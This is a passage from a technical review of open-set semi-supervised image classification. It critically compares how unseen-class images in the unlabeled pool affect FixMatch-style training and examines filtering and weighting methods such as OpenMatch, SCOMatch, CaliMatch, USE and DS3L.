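The index is 0 if the average prediction is spread evenly over the classes. It reaches its maximum, $\ln K$ (2.30 for ten classes), if the model assigns all the probability for every image to the same class. Han and colleagues computed a similar divergence from counts of pseudo-labels, but this index also includes images that the confidence threshold keeps out of training.

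When house-number digits from SVHN made up half the unlabeled pool, FixMatch's accuracy was 70.5%, compared with 71.3% on the clean pool. That difference is far smaller than the 4 to 6 point variation between runs, but the index rose from 0.143 to 0.552. With CIFAR-100 as the labeled task, accuracy fell from 43.2% to 39.2% while the index rose from 0.16 to 1.43. Chen, Fu and colleagues call this pattern accuracy masking and take it as a sign of hidden degradation.

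Most of the increase may just be arithmetic. Suppose the model spreads the CIFAR-10 images evenly over the ten classes and assigns every digit to "cat" with certainty. Digits are half of the batch, so the average probability is 0.55 for "cat" and 0.05 for each other class. The index is then

$$0.55 \ln 5.5 + 9 \times 0.05 \ln 0.5 \approx 0.63$$

This is more than the 0.552 they measured, although in the example the model treats the CIFAR-10 images perfectly. With 100 classes, the same calculation gives 1.64. The index thus shows that the model puts most of the digits into one or a few classes, as Han and colleagues found for vehicles. To show that the model handles its own classes worse, one would need to compute the index on the CIFAR-10 images alone. Another of their diagnostics comes closer to this. It measures the distance between the average scores of a class's labeled images and those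 of the unlabeled images accepted for that class, and it hardly changed (0.129 on the clean pool and 0.131 with digits).

### Few false labels, large losses

In the tests by Chen, Fu and colleagues, unseen-class images rarely passed FixMatch's threshold. For each source of these images, the table shows their pass rate as a percentage of the CIFAR-10 images' pass rate, and the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when they make up half the unlabeled pool.

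| Added images | Pass ratio, FixMatch | Accuracy change, FixMatch | Accuracy change, FlexMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 2.2% | −8.8 | −14.9 |
| STL-10 | 2.0% | −8.0 | −10.8 |
| MNIST digits | 1.6% | −3.5 | −8.7 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.1% | −2.3 | −8.2 |
| SVHN digits | 2.8% | −0.8 | −9.8 |

These ratios weaken the case for the feedback loop as an explanation. When CIFAR-100 makes up half the pool, at most five unseen-class images per training step receive a pseudo-label. A model with 63% accuracy probably makes more than five mistakes on the 224 CIFAR-10 images in the same step. The ratio also doesn't predict how much accuracy falls, since SVHN images received pseudo-labels most often but reduced FixMatch's accuracy the least.

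Some of the harm may come from the model training less on seen-class images, even though the pool still contains all of them. Half of each 448-image unlabeled batch now consists of unseen-class images, which the threshold mostly rejects. The number of training steps stays the same (51,200), so the model trains on each CIFAR-10 image about 230 times instead of 460. FixMatch also divides the unlabeled loss by 448 however many images pass the threshold, so the correct pseudo-labels in a batch have roughly half their former total weight.

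Halving the useful data per step probably does more harm here than it would in a long run, because a model that is still improving when training stops should suffer from the loss. FixMatch's default training has about 20 times as many steps, and the shorter run may also be why Chen, Fu and colleagues reached only 71% on a clean pool.

A clean test would train on only 224 CIFAR-10 images per step while still dividing the loss by 448. Neither study ran one. Gaussian noise is the closest substitute, since it contains nothing to learn. It lowered FixMatch's accuracy by 2.3 points, about a quarter of the drop from CIFAR-100, and FlexMatch's by 8.2 points, more than half. Diluted batches might account for drops of about this size. But FixMatch's drop was within the variation between its runs, and small amounts of noise seemed to help. With 20% noise in the pool, accuracy was 76.5%, five points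 above the clean run.

Noise images can also lower FlexMatch's class thresholds, a separate effect from dilution. FlexMatch sets each class's threshold by dividing the class's count of confident images by the largest class count or the number of images that have never passed 0.95, whichever is larger. If 50,000 noise images never pass, the divisor stays at 50,000 or more. A class with 5,000 confident images then gets a ratio of at most 0.1 and a threshold of at most 0.05, which every image passes. The second divisor was meant for the start of training, but with enough unfamiliar images it could keep the thresholds low permanently.

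Dilution can't explain all the harm, because at worst it makes the unlabeled data useless, which should leave the model about as accurate as the labeled-only baseline. In the tests by He, Dong and colleagues, FixMatch fell 25 points below that baseline, so the unseen-class images must have done active damage there. Chen, Fu and colleagues report no labeled-only baseline, so the accuracy losses they found could come from either active damage or a missing benefit.

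He, Dong and colleagues also tested ORCA and SORL, two open-world methods that put unseen classes into groups of their own. As unseen-class images were added, accuracy on seen classes rose from 51.2% to 68.2% for ORCA and from 50.2% to 72.9% for SORL. This is another hint that the harm comes from having no class for the unseen images, though the methods also differ from FixMatch in other ways.

The low pass ratios themselves may not be reliable:

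- In the experiments of Fan and colleagues, vehicles passed the threshold about as often as animals did.
- If FlexMatch's thresholds really drop to 0.05, practically all the noise should get in. Chen, Fu and colleagues report a ratio of 1.2% for it. Perhaps they measured the ratio against a fixed 0.95, or used a version of FlexMatch with a different divisor.
- An index of 0.552 with digits as half the pool requires confident predictions on the digits. If the CIFAR-10 images are evenly spread and the digits all favor one class, that class must get an average probability of about 0.94 on the digits. It would be odd if almost none of them reached 0.95.
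- STL-10 images passed only 2.0% as often as CIFAR-10 images, although many of them show the same kinds of objects.

STL-10 is also a poor example of unseen classes, because nine of its ten labeled classes exist in CIFAR-10 and only the monkey class is new. Its large unlabeled part contains other animals and vehicles, so the share of images from unseen classes is unknown. When FixMatch labels an STL-10 airplane "airplane", the label is correct. The eight-point loss with STL-10 is therefore hard to attribute to unseen classes, and differences in image style or diluted batches are more likely causes. Chen, Liu and colleagues used a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar images that excludes every category shared with the labeled data.

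### Near and far unseen classes

Chen, Fu and colleagues conclude that near unseen classes do more damage than far ones, while He, Dong and colleagues conclude the opposite for most methods. The two studies have three methods and one far source, MNIST, in common, and in both the added images made up about half the pool. The table compares the changes in accuracy, in points. Each figure from He, Dong and colleagues is an average over five runs, each of which added images from a different single class.

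| Method | Near: other CIFAR-10 classes (He, Dong and colleagues) | Far: MNIST (He, Dong and colleagues) | Near: CIFAR-100 (Chen, Fu and colleagues) | Far: MNIST (Chen, Fu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | −3.0 | +8.5 | −8.8 | −3.5 |
| FlexMatch | −11.0 | −16.3 | −14.9 | −8.7 |
| SoftMatch | −8.4 | −12.0 | −12.7 | −4.4 |

For FixMatch the studies agree that the near classes were worse. For the other two methods they disagree, and there are several possible reasons.

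First, "near" means different things in the two studies. He, Dong and colleagues added 5,000 images of one class at a time, taken from the same collection as the labeled images. Chen, Fu and colleagues added 50,000 images from 100 classes. The single classes also had very different effects, as trucks and frogs did on FixMatch, so an average over five of them hides large differences.

The networks may also react differently to far images because of batch normalization, a layer that rescales each feature using its mean and variance in the current batch. *Robust Semi-Supervised Learning with Out of Distribution Data* (Zhao, Killamsetty and colleagues, 2020) studied this with VAT on two interlocking half-moons of points. Without batch normalization, added points moved the decision boundary a lot if they were close to it and hardly at all if they were far away. With batch normalization, far points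 distorted the boundary too. The method relies on each batch coming from one distribution, and a mixture of animals and digits gives a mean and variance that fit neither. The layer also keeps running averages of the mean and variance for use at test time, so the error carries over to the test images. Freezing these averages on unlabeled data, a common trick, only partly solved the problem.

Whether far images do harm may therefore depend on implementation details, such as whether labeled and unlabeled images pass through the network in one batch or separately. Both studies used networks with batch normalization, but they may have batched the images differently.

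The results of Chen, Liu and colleagues partly fit this explanation. Their experiments used vision transformers, which normally rescale each image separately, so SVHN's digits can't distort the statistics of other images. With 200 labels on CIFAR-100 and an unseen-class share of 80%, FixMatch's accuracy fell from 67.5% to 64.0% with Tiny ImageNet (near) but rose to 69.6% with SVHN (far). MixMatch's accuracy, however, fell from 63.4% to 58.7% with Tiny ImageNet and to 49.1% with SVHN. MixMatch has no confidence threshold, so it trains on every digit and also blends digits into other images. That may be enough to make far images harmful even without batch normalization.

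The distinction between near and far may be too crude. Calderon-Ramirez and colleagues tested whether unlabeled data that look related to the task work better. For FashionMNIST, a set of small gray pictures of clothes, they tried product photographs of fashion items and unrelated photographs from Tiny ImageNet. With 150 labels and no seen-class images in the pool, MixMatch reached 54.0% accuracy with the fashion photographs and 79.4% with Tiny ImageNet, compared with 72.0% for the labeled-only baseline.

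A measured distance between the labeled and unlabeled images predicted accuracy much better than the apparent topic did. The distance is based on small samples of both sets, passed through a network pretrained on ImageNet. It adds up the differences between the two samples' distributions of values for each of the network's 512 features, then subtracts the same sum for the labeled set compared with itself. With one version of this measure, the correlation between distance and accuracy ranged from −0.79 to −0.95. This result is only for MixMatch, and the unlabeled sources included pure noise, which makes a strong correlation easier to get. Still, two collections that a person would both call "far" can evidently be at very different distances from the labeled data.

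### Best checkpoint or last epochs

Chen, Fu and colleagues report the highest test accuracy a run reached at any point in training, but they average their diagnostics over the last ten epochs. The 70.5% accuracy and the index of 0.552 for SVHN may therefore describe the model at different times. If accuracy peaked early and then fell, the problem would have been visible in the final accuracy, and the "masking" would come from reporting the best checkpoint.

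Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clean run climbs to 71% accuracy and stays there, while a contaminated run reaches 70% halfway through and then declines to 55%. Unseen classes lower accuracy by one point if we compare the best checkpoints, but by 16 if we compare the last epochs. The feedback loop would lead to such a decline, and Wallin and colleagues saw one in their experiments. In *C-Score*, when the pool contained many SVHN digits, the average entropy of FixMatch's predictions fell early in training and rose again later. That suggests the model became less stable late in training, but the published numbers don't include accuracy at the end.

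Reporting the best checkpoint can also inflate accuracy even when nothing goes wrong in training, because the highest of 200 noisy measurements is usually too high. The inflation is larger for runs that fluctuate more. Calderon-Ramirez and colleagues likewise report the model that did best on the test data, explaining that overfitting is very likely with so few labels. Their finding that half-contaminated pools usually help therefore applies to models stopped when they did best on the test data.

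Oliver and colleagues used a stricter rule and reported test error at the point where error on a separate validation set was lowest. This requires more labeled images. Their standard CIFAR-10 setup had 5,000 validation images for only 4,000 training labels, a practice they themselves criticize. They calculate that estimating a model's error to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes nearly 20,000 validation images. A project with 40 or 100 labels can't identify its best checkpoint this way, so the accuracy at the end of training is closer to what it would get.

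## Detecting unseen-class samples and leaving them out

Self-training goes wrong on an unseen class when an airplane labeled "bird" passes the confidence threshold and enters the loss. Filtering methods try to break the feedback loop at this point. They add a detector, which estimates whether an image belongs to any seen class, and train the classifier only on the images that the detector accepts. For FixMatch, this adds a second condition to the unlabeled loss:

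$$\ell_u = \frac{1}{\mu B}\sum_{b=1}^{\mu B} \mathbb{1}\big[\max(q_b) \ge \tau\big]\; \mathbb{1}\big[d(u_b) \ge \tau_d\big]\; H\big(\hat{q}_b,\, p(\mathcal{A}(u_b))\big)$$

$d(u_b)$ is the detector's score for "belongs to a seen class" and $\tau_d$ is its cutoff. A rejected airplane produces no gradient, so it can't raise the "bird" score of similar airplanes. But if the detector accepts an airplane, the feedback loop continues as before, and if it rejects a horse, the classifier loses a useful training image.

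### Two early filters

UASD (2020) uses the classifier's own confidence to detect unseen-class images. It averages the network's predictions from many points in training, uses the average as a soft target, and discards images with low confidence. Averaging helps when predictions fluctuate. If an airplane's "bird" probability jumps between 0.50 and 0.97, the average stays well below 0.95. Averaging doesn't help when the network classifies an airplane as "bird" with high confidence every time.

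UASD's results were weak even when it was new. *OpenMatch* (Saito, Kim and Saenko, 2021) left it out of the comparison because its published error rates on CIFAR-10 with 400 labels per class were above 20%, while the paper's own labeled-only baseline had an error of 20.0%. *SCOMatch* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) later reported 77.6% accuracy for UASD with an unseen-class share of 30%, compared with about 81% for FixMatch, which has no detector.

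*Multi-Task Curriculum Framework for Open-Set Semi-Supervised Learning* (MTCF) trains a separate detector together with the classifier. It alternates between updating the network's weights and updating each unlabeled image's score, which estimates the probability that the image comes from an unseen class. Images with scores below a cutoff join the labeled ones in MixMatch training. MTCF sets the cutoff with Otsu's method, which splits the scores into the two most clearly separated groups. According to Saito and colleagues, this cutoff doesn't adapt well to changes in the share of unseen-class images.

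MTCF's detector also has trouble when there are many classes. Bae, Kim and Do (2025) reran MTCF and report in the supplement to *CaliMatch* that the detector assigned every test image in CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet to the seen classes. In their CIFAR-10 run, training broke down around epoch 80 of 100 because the detector's gradients exploded.

### OpenMatch

OpenMatch combines FixMatch with a detector made of $K$ one-vs-all binary classifiers, one for each seen class. As in SSB, the detector shares one network with the main classifier, which is an ordinary softmax over the $K$ seen classes. The binary classifier for class $j$ outputs two probabilities, $p^j(\text{in} \mid x)$ and $p^j(\text{out} \mid x)$, that sum to one. Since each class has its own pair, all six animal classifiers can reject the same airplane.

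The labeled images train the binary classifiers with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{ova} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\Big[-\log p^{y_b}(\text{in} \mid x_b) \;-\; \min_{i \ne y_b} \log p^{i}(\text{out} \mid x_b)\Big]$$

For a labeled horse image, the first term trains the horse classifier to accept it. The second term trains only one of the other five classifiers, the one that gives the image the highest probability of "in". If that is the deer classifier, with a probability of 0.30, the second term is $-\ln 0.70 \approx 0.36$, and the bird, cat, dog and frog classifiers get no gradient from this image. This concentrates the loss on the boundaries between similar classes.

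Two more losses use the unlabeled images. The first is the entropy of the binary predictions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{em} = -\frac{1}{\mu B}\sum_{b=1}^{\mu B}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\;\sum_{t \in \{\text{in},\,\text{out}\}} p^j(t \mid u_b)\log p^j(t \mid u_b)$$

Minimizing it pushes every binary classifier toward a clear decision. The second is a consistency loss between two random crops of the same image, $\mathcal{T}_1(u_b)$ and $\mathcal{T}_2(u_b)$:

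$$\mathcal{L}_{oc} = \frac{1}{\mu B}\sum_{b=1}^{\mu B}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\;\sum_{t \in \{\text{in},\,\text{out}\}} \big|p^j(t \mid \mathcal{T}_1(u_b)) - p^j(t \mid \mathcal{T}_2(u_b))\big|^2$$

If the bird classifier accepts one crop of an airplane image with probability 0.6 and the other with 0.4, this loss pulls the two values together without turning either into a hard label. Saito and colleagues chose soft targets because an airplane has no labeled neighbors, so any hard label would be unreliable.

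Training runs as follows.

1. For the first 10 of 512 epochs, the network trains on the labeled images and on the two unlabeled detector losses. With 1,024 steps per epoch, that is about 10,000 steps without any pseudo-labels.
2. After that, the detector goes through the whole pool once per epoch. For each image it takes the softmax classifier's top class $\hat{y}$ and rejects the image if $p^{\hat{y}}(\text{in} \mid u) < 0.5$.
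3. FixMatch, with its usual confidence threshold, trains on the accepted images only, alongside the other losses.

An airplane image with a "bird" probability of 0.967 is left out if the bird classifier gives it 0.3. The detector selects samples again every epoch, so a wrong decision can change later.

The consistency loss accounts for much of the detector's quality. In training without FixMatch, adding this loss raised the detector's AUROC on CIFAR-10 with 400 labels per class from 75.8% to 96.8%. Applying the same kind of loss to the softmax classifier, as UASD does, gave an AUROC of 88.5%. With 100 labels per class, the full OpenMatch method reached 92.9% accuracy on the six animal classes, compared with 70.2% for FixMatch and 69.5% for the labeled-only baseline. This comparison was probably too favorable to OpenMatch, since FixMatch did about as well in later experiments by Fan and colleagues,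 which used a quarter as many labels.

One limitation, according to Saito and colleagues, is that unseen classes are hard to detect when they resemble seen ones. A lack of labels turned out to be a bigger problem.

### The detector's own feedback loop

OpenMatch's detector learns to recognize horses from the same few labeled horse images as the classifier, then trains on its own decisions about unlabeled images. Its mistakes can therefore grow in the same way as the classifier's.

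The entropy loss shows how. Let $m$ be the "in" score minus the "out" score of one binary classifier, so that $p = 1/(1+e^{-m})$ is its probability of accepting the image. A gradient step of size 1 on the entropy changes the gap by

$$\Delta m = 2m\,p(1-p)$$

The change has the same sign as $m$. If the bird classifier accepts an airplane with probability 0.55, the step raises the probability to about 0.57. If the horse classifier accepts an unusual horse with probability 0.45, the step lowers it to about 0.43. Each probability moves further from 0.5, and the labeled images mostly determine which side it starts on. OpenMatch gives this loss a weight of only 0.1, so the real steps are smaller. The consistency loss keeps two crops of an image on the same side of 0.5, whether or not that side is right.

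Wang and colleagues call this problem overtrusting. The few labeled images don't represent their classes well, so the detector draws a boundary around them that is too narrow or otherwise wrong. Self-training starts from that boundary and can't correct it. Their rerun of OpenMatch on CIFAR-10 supports this argument. With 50 labels for each of the six animal classes, OpenMatch reached 91.3% accuracy and a detector AUROC of 99.4%. With 25 labels per class, accuracy was 54.9% and the AUROC was 62.5%, not far from guessing. Such a sudden drop would be expected if the detector's early decisions reinforce themselves, although the experiment doesn't isolate that cause.

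Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse Teacher-Students for Deep Safe Semi-Supervised Learning under Class Mismatch*, argue that training one model both to classify seen classes and to detect unseen-class samples favors accuracy on the seen classes. Over time, the model gets better at telling horses from deer and worse at recognizing that an airplane is neither. They use a separate model for each task.

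More labels don't remove the problem if unrelated images dominate the unlabeled pool. Augustin and Hein (2020), in *Out-distribution aware Self-training in an Open World Setting*, trained on all of CIFAR-10's labels and drew pseudo-labeled images from a collection of 79 million small web images, in which unrelated images outnumbered those of the ten classes by roughly 100 to 1. They filtered the pool with a strict threshold for each class, set so that only 0.2% of a separate set of unrelated images would pass, and ran three rounds of self-training. The selection got worse with each round, and by the end the model labeled almost all pictures of people "horse" or "dog".

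Test error on CIFAR-10 hardly showed this. It fell from 3.89% before self-training to 3.07% after the third round, while the AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 from unrelated images fell from 92.7% to 85.7%. On CIFAR-100, the threshold derived from unrelated images didn't help. Augustin and Hein conclude that such a threshold is useful only if the model's confidence ranks the images reliably, so their own method also trains the model to be less confident on the unlabeled pool.

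### SCOMatch: collecting examples of the unseen classes

Ordinary self-training starts with labeled examples of every class and refines the class boundaries from there. Wang and colleagues noticed that only the "unknown" group has no labeled examples, so the detector has to infer it from the seen classes. Their method, SCOMatch, uses a single softmax with $K+1$ outputs, one for each of the $K$ seen classes and one for "unknown", and collects examples of the "unknown" class during training.

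The training examples for the "unknown" label come from a short queue of unlabeled images. At every step, the model computes the highest probability among the $K$ seen classes for each unlabeled image in the batch, and the image with the lowest value joins the queue. The queue holds $8K$ images, or 48 for the six animal classes, and the oldest image leaves when a new one arrives. A horse added by mistake therefore leaves after 48 steps. Each step then trains on a batch of labeled animals and an equal number of images from the queue, labeled "unknown".

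Pseudo-labeling also covers all $K+1$ classes. Because "unknown" may contain many different classes, SCOMatch adjusts its threshold separately,

$$\tau^{ood} = \frac{\sigma(\text{unknown})}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma(k)}\;\tau$$

where $\sigma(c)$ is the number of images that the model assigns to class $c$ with a confidence above $\tau$. Fixed limits keep the value between a minimum and $\tau$. A further loss trains the $K$ seen-class outputs on the images whose pseudo-label is one of the seen classes, so that the filter still protects the main task.

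Early in training the queue contains many animals, but its quality improves quickly. With 25 labels per class on CIFAR-10, SCOMatch reached 94.1% accuracy on the seen classes, compared with 91.9% for FixMatch and 54.9% for OpenMatch. The gain over FixMatch is modest, and on CIFAR-100 with 55 seen classes it was about a point, no more than the variation between runs. Open-set accuracy improved much more, from 55.0% for FixMatch to 95.4% in the CIFAR-10 ablation. With separate output layers for the $K$-class and $(K+1)$-class tasks, it was only 54.3%, which the researchers attribute to a conflict between the two tasks and to the $K$-class layer relying too heavily on the labeled images.

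The results depend heavily on the training setup. Wang, Xiang and colleagues and Bae and colleagues both tested SCOMatch on Tiny ImageNet with 100 seen classes, 100 labels per class, 40,000 unlabeled images and an unseen-class share of 30%. Wang and colleagues report 54.2% accuracy. Bae and colleagues report 44.1%, below the 46.1% they got from FixMatch, and they also found that SCOMatch's detector did worse than OpenMatch's. One known difference is that Wang and colleagues used six times as many unlabeled as labeled images per step, while Bae and colleagues list a batch size of 50 for both.

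### CaliMatch: correcting overconfidence

FixMatch's threshold and OpenMatch's cutoff both rely on well-calibrated probabilities. For example, about 95% of the predictions a well-calibrated model makes with a confidence of 0.95 are correct. Deep networks are usually overconfident, so wrong pseudo-labels pass the threshold and the detector accepts unseen-class images with unjustified certainty. CaliMatch builds on OpenMatch and corrects the probabilities of both the classifier and the detector during training.

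1. Every epoch, CaliMatch sorts a set of labeled validation images into 30 bins by the model's confidence and computes the accuracy in each bin.
2. For each labeled training image $i$, it looks up the bin that matches the model's current confidence. The accuracy in that bin, $\gamma_i$, becomes the target for the true class, and the other $K-1$ classes each get $(1-\gamma_i)/(K-1)$.
3. The network learns these softened targets through a temperature $T_M$, which divides all the class scores before the softmax. $T_M$ starts at 1.5 and is itself a trained parameter.
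4. The detector gets the same treatment, with its own bins and its own temperature.

Suppose the model gives a labeled horse image a confidence of 0.97, but only 85% of the validation images in that confidence bin are classified correctly. The target for "horse" is then 0.85, and each of the other five animals gets 0.03. The temperature strongly affects which predictions pass the threshold. With six classes, a top score 4.55 above five equal scores gives a probability of 0.95, but dividing the scores by a temperature of 1.5 lowers it to about 0.81.

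An unlabeled image enters training if it meets two conditions:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\,q_k > 0.5 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_k p_k > 0.95$$

Here $p_k$ is the classifier's calibrated probability for class $k$, and $q_k$ is the binary classifier's probability. If the top class's $p_k$ is above 0.95, the sum differs from that class's $q_k$ by less than 0.05. The rule is therefore almost the same as OpenMatch's, and any gain has to come from better probabilities.

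Bae and colleagues compared OpenMatch and CaliMatch with an unseen-class share of 60%. Each cell in the table gives OpenMatch's result first and CaliMatch's second. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. F1 measures how well the detector finds unseen-class images, and its best value is 1.

| Dataset | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error, classifier | Calibration error, detector | F1, detector |
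|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 95.67 / 96.56 | 0.026 / 0.006 | 0.105 / 0.036 | 0.858 / 0.889 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.19 / 87.62 | 0.115 / 0.029 | 0.126 / 0.064 | 0.881 / 0.883 |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.65 / 68.56 | 0.256 / 0.025 | 0.338 / 0.114 | 0.696 / 0.687 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 44.02 / 44.66 | 0.413 / 0.233 | 0.396 / 0.238 | 0.688 / 0.691 |

CaliMatch greatly improved calibration and raised accuracy by one to three points, but it barely improved the detection of unseen classes. On CIFAR-10, most of the accuracy gain came from calibrating the classifier. Calibrating only the classifier gave 87.57%, almost the same as calibrating both the classifier and the detector, and calibrating only the detector gave 86.47%. On CIFAR-100, the full gain required calibrating both. On ImageNet, with 500 seen and 500 unseen classes, CaliMatch reached 63.04%, 1.24 points above OpenMatch.

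The differences were larger when the researchers changed the network but kept the same settings. With DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10, OpenMatch reached 71.60% accuracy, below the labeled-only baseline of 75.20%, while CaliMatch reached 80.81%. Filtering out unseen-class samples therefore doesn't guarantee that unlabeled data won't lower accuracy.

CaliMatch needs many labels for its corrections. According to the supplement, the validation set is 10% of the training data. If that refers to the full 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, it is 5,000 images, about twice the 2,400 labeled images used for training. A project with 30 labels couldn't fill 30 bins. The softened targets also come only from labeled images, so they correct the model's confidence about animals and can affect its confidence about airplanes only indirectly.

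### Disagreement between heads

*Diversify and Conquer* (2025) also addresses the problem of detectors that depend on the labeled set. With few labels, a detector based on a single model can fail so badly that semi-supervised learning works better without it. The paper's method, DAC, trains a network with several prediction heads on the unlabeled data so that the heads agree on seen-class images and have different biases on unseen-class ones. DAC then treats an image as unseen-class if the heads disagree on it.

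DAC relies on the fact that many different classifiers can fit a few labels equally well. Labels for 30 animals, for example, don't determine how a classifier should label an airplane. One head may classify it as "bird" and another as "frog", while they have less room to differ on a typical horse. Voting between models can't correct the airplane's label, but DAC uses only whether the votes differ, which can help identify unseen-class samples even if every vote is wrong.

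### USE: filtering once, before training

USE avoids the detector's feedback loop by filtering the pool only once. Chen, Liu and colleagues train a proxy model on the labeled images alone and compute the entropy $h(x)$ of its prediction, a value between 0 and $\ln K$, for every unlabeled image. They then estimate the density of the entropy values, $\hat{p}(u)$, and compare it with a flat density of $1/\ln K$, which represents a pool with no structure. The cutoff $u^*$ is the first point where the density falls to the flat level:

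$$u^* = \min\Big\{u \in (0, \ln K)\;:\; \hat{p}(u) = \tfrac{1}{\ln K},\;\; \hat{p}'(u) \le 0\Big\}$$

USE discards all images above the entropy cutoff, and any semi-supervised method can then train on the rest. With CIFAR-100 as the labeled task, seen-class images clustered at low entropy and SVHN digits at high entropy. Tiny ImageNet images were spread almost evenly across the entropy range, so many images from unseen classes that resemble the seen ones must get through. Because the proxy never trains on pseudo-labels, its mistakes can't grow, but nothing corrects them later.

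The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100 in percent, averaged over unseen-class shares from 0% to 80%, without and with USE.

| Method | 200 labels, Tiny ImageNet | 200 labels, SVHN | 1,000 labels, Tiny ImageNet | 1,000 labels, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 65.70 / 66.96 | 67.80 / 66.93 | 82.70 / 84.46 | 83.80 / 85.04 |
| UDA | 69.15 / 69.71 | 71.57 / 70.31 | 82.88 / 84.46 | 83.72 / 85.17 |
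| MixMatch | 62.60 / 66.11 | 54.25 / 65.95 | 79.99 / 80.49 | 78.98 / 80.15 |
| VAT | 61.79 / 71.48 | 70.34 / 71.94 | 81.03 / 83.70 | 83.30 / 84.38 |

USE helps most with methods that have no confidence threshold, such as MixMatch. FixMatch already filters out most digits, and with 200 labels, adding USE made it worse on the SVHN pools. The loss was largest, about 3.5 points, when SVHN made up 80% of the pool. For Yelp review classification, the differences were all below one point.

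Part of the gain has nothing to do with unseen classes. With 1,000 labels and a pool of only seen-class images, USE raised FixMatch's accuracy from 79.4% to 85.4%. Without that run, FixMatch's average gain in the Tiny ImageNet column falls from 1.8 to 0.9 points. Either the unfiltered run on that pool was unlucky, or removing doubtful seen-class images also helps because many of their pseudo-labels would have been wrong.

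### What strict filtering discards

A strict detector also rejects seen-class images that look different from the labeled ones, such as a horse photographed from behind. Chen, Shao and colleagues, whose own method, gradient rectification, adjusts the updates instead of the selection, argue that with few labels no detector can reliably tell such an image from an unseen class. It then keeps mainly the easy images, from which the classifier learns little that it didn't already know. They call this feature starvation. (By their own measurements, a difficult horse with the label "deer" does more damage than an airplane, so rejecting it is a loss only if the classifier would have labeled it correctly.)

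In their 2026 rerun, filtering may have greatly reduced accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with six seen classes and five labels per class, OpenMatch reached 47.3% on the seen classes and unfiltered FixMatch reached 83.7%. The table lists seen-class accuracy, in percent, for this rerun and the other comparisons of the two methods on the same six animal classes.

| Labels per class | Source | Labeled-only | FixMatch | OpenMatch |
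|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Chen, Shao and colleagues | 26.7 | 83.7 | 47.3 |
| 10 | Chen, Shao and colleagues | 29.3 | 90.7 | 51.2 |
| 25 | Chen, Shao and colleagues | 38.3 | 93.5 | 64.7 |
| 25 | Wang, Xiang and colleagues | – | 91.9 | 54.9 |
| 50 | Wang, Xiang and colleagues | – | 91.3 | 91.3 |
| 100 | Saito and colleagues | 69.5 | 70.2 | 92.9 |
| 400 (60% unseen) | Bae and colleagues | 77.0 | 85.5 | 86.2 |

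Two groups independently found that OpenMatch is far behind FixMatch with 25 labels or fewer. The 36-point gap at five labels is many times the variation between runs, which was about 5 points for FixMatch and 1 for OpenMatch. With 50 labels or more, the filter mostly makes no difference, except in the original comparison, where FixMatch was weak. OpenMatch never fell below the labeled-only baseline in these rows, but it lost most of the benefit of the unlabeled data.

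The rerun isn't evidence that training on vehicles helps the classifier, because FixMatch probably also trained on many more animals than OpenMatch did. In the experiments of Fan and colleagues, removing only the vehicles, as a perfect detector would, lowered the score by about 3 points, while an overly strict detector lowered it by 44. This suggests that the missing animals matter more than the missing vehicles. Chen, Shao and colleagues don't report how many animals and vehicles OpenMatch accepted in their rerun, so this explanation remains an inference.

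The result also does not apply to all filtering. DAC uses a detector too, but with five labels per class it reached 86.7%, slightly above FixMatch. IOMatch, which gives unseen-class samples a target of their own, reached 89.9%. On CIFAR-100 with 50 seen classes and five labels each, OpenMatch reached 44.6%, only about 8 points below FixMatch's 52.3%. MTCF did worse than OpenMatch in all these settings.

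Chen, Shao and colleagues report each method's best checkpoint, chosen by accuracy on validation images from the seen classes. That would hide any late decline in FixMatch's accuracy, so the gap at the end of training may be smaller.

Accuracy on seen classes also doesn't measure how well the detector recognizes unseen classes at test time, which is its other purpose. FixMatch has no output for "unknown", so the rerun reports no open-set accuracy for it. OpenMatch has one, but it performed poorly with few labels. On ImageNet-30, with 20 seen and 10 unseen classes, its open-set accuracy was 14.8% with 1% of the images labeled and 61.5% with 5%, compared with 77.8% and 87.8% for DAC.

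## Limiting how far a wrong label can change the model

A detector tries to keep false labels out of training. Other methods let some of them in and limit how much they can change the model. Bae and colleagues prove a bound that covers both strategies. Suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the pseudo-labels in an unlabeled batch $B_u$ is wrong, and no single wrong label shifts the gradient by more than $B$. Training on the batch then differs from training on only its correctly labeled seen-class images by at most

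$$B\,\varepsilon\,|B_u|$$

With 448 images and 5% wrong labels, the limit is about 22 times $B$. The error reaches that limit only if all 22 wrong gradients point the same way. If they pointed in random directions, they would add up to about 4.7 times $B$, because a sum of random steps grows with the square root of their number. The error is therefore much larger when the wrong labels agree, as when airplanes all get the label "bird".

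### DS3L: learning how much each image counts

*Safe Deep Semi-Supervised Learning for Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposes DS3L. According to *Rethinking Safe Semi-supervised Learning* (2023), "safe" in this literature means that a model that uses unlabeled data should not do worse than a simple supervised one.

DS3L gives each unlabeled image a weight $w(x_i;\alpha)$, which a function with parameters $\alpha$ computes from the image. For a given $\alpha$, the classifier's parameters are

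$$\hat\theta(\alpha) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(h(x_i;\theta), y_i\big) + \sum_{i=n+1}^{n+m} w(x_i;\alpha)\,\Omega(x_i;\theta)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on the $n$ labeled images and $\Omega$ the loss on the $m$ unlabeled ones. DS3L then chooses the $\alpha$ whose classifier has the lowest loss on the labeled images:

$$\hat\alpha = \arg\min_\alpha \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(h(x_i;\hat\theta(\alpha)), y_i\big)$$

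Solving this exactly would mean training a classifier to the end for every candidate $\alpha$. DS3L alternates instead.

1. Update the classifier by one step, using the current weights.
2. Compute the loss of the updated classifier on labeled images.
3. Differentiate that loss with respect to $\alpha$, through the step just taken, and adjust $\alpha$ to lower it.

The chain rule shows what the third step rewards. If each image had a weight $w_i$ of its own, the labeled loss after a step of size $\eta$ would change with that weight by

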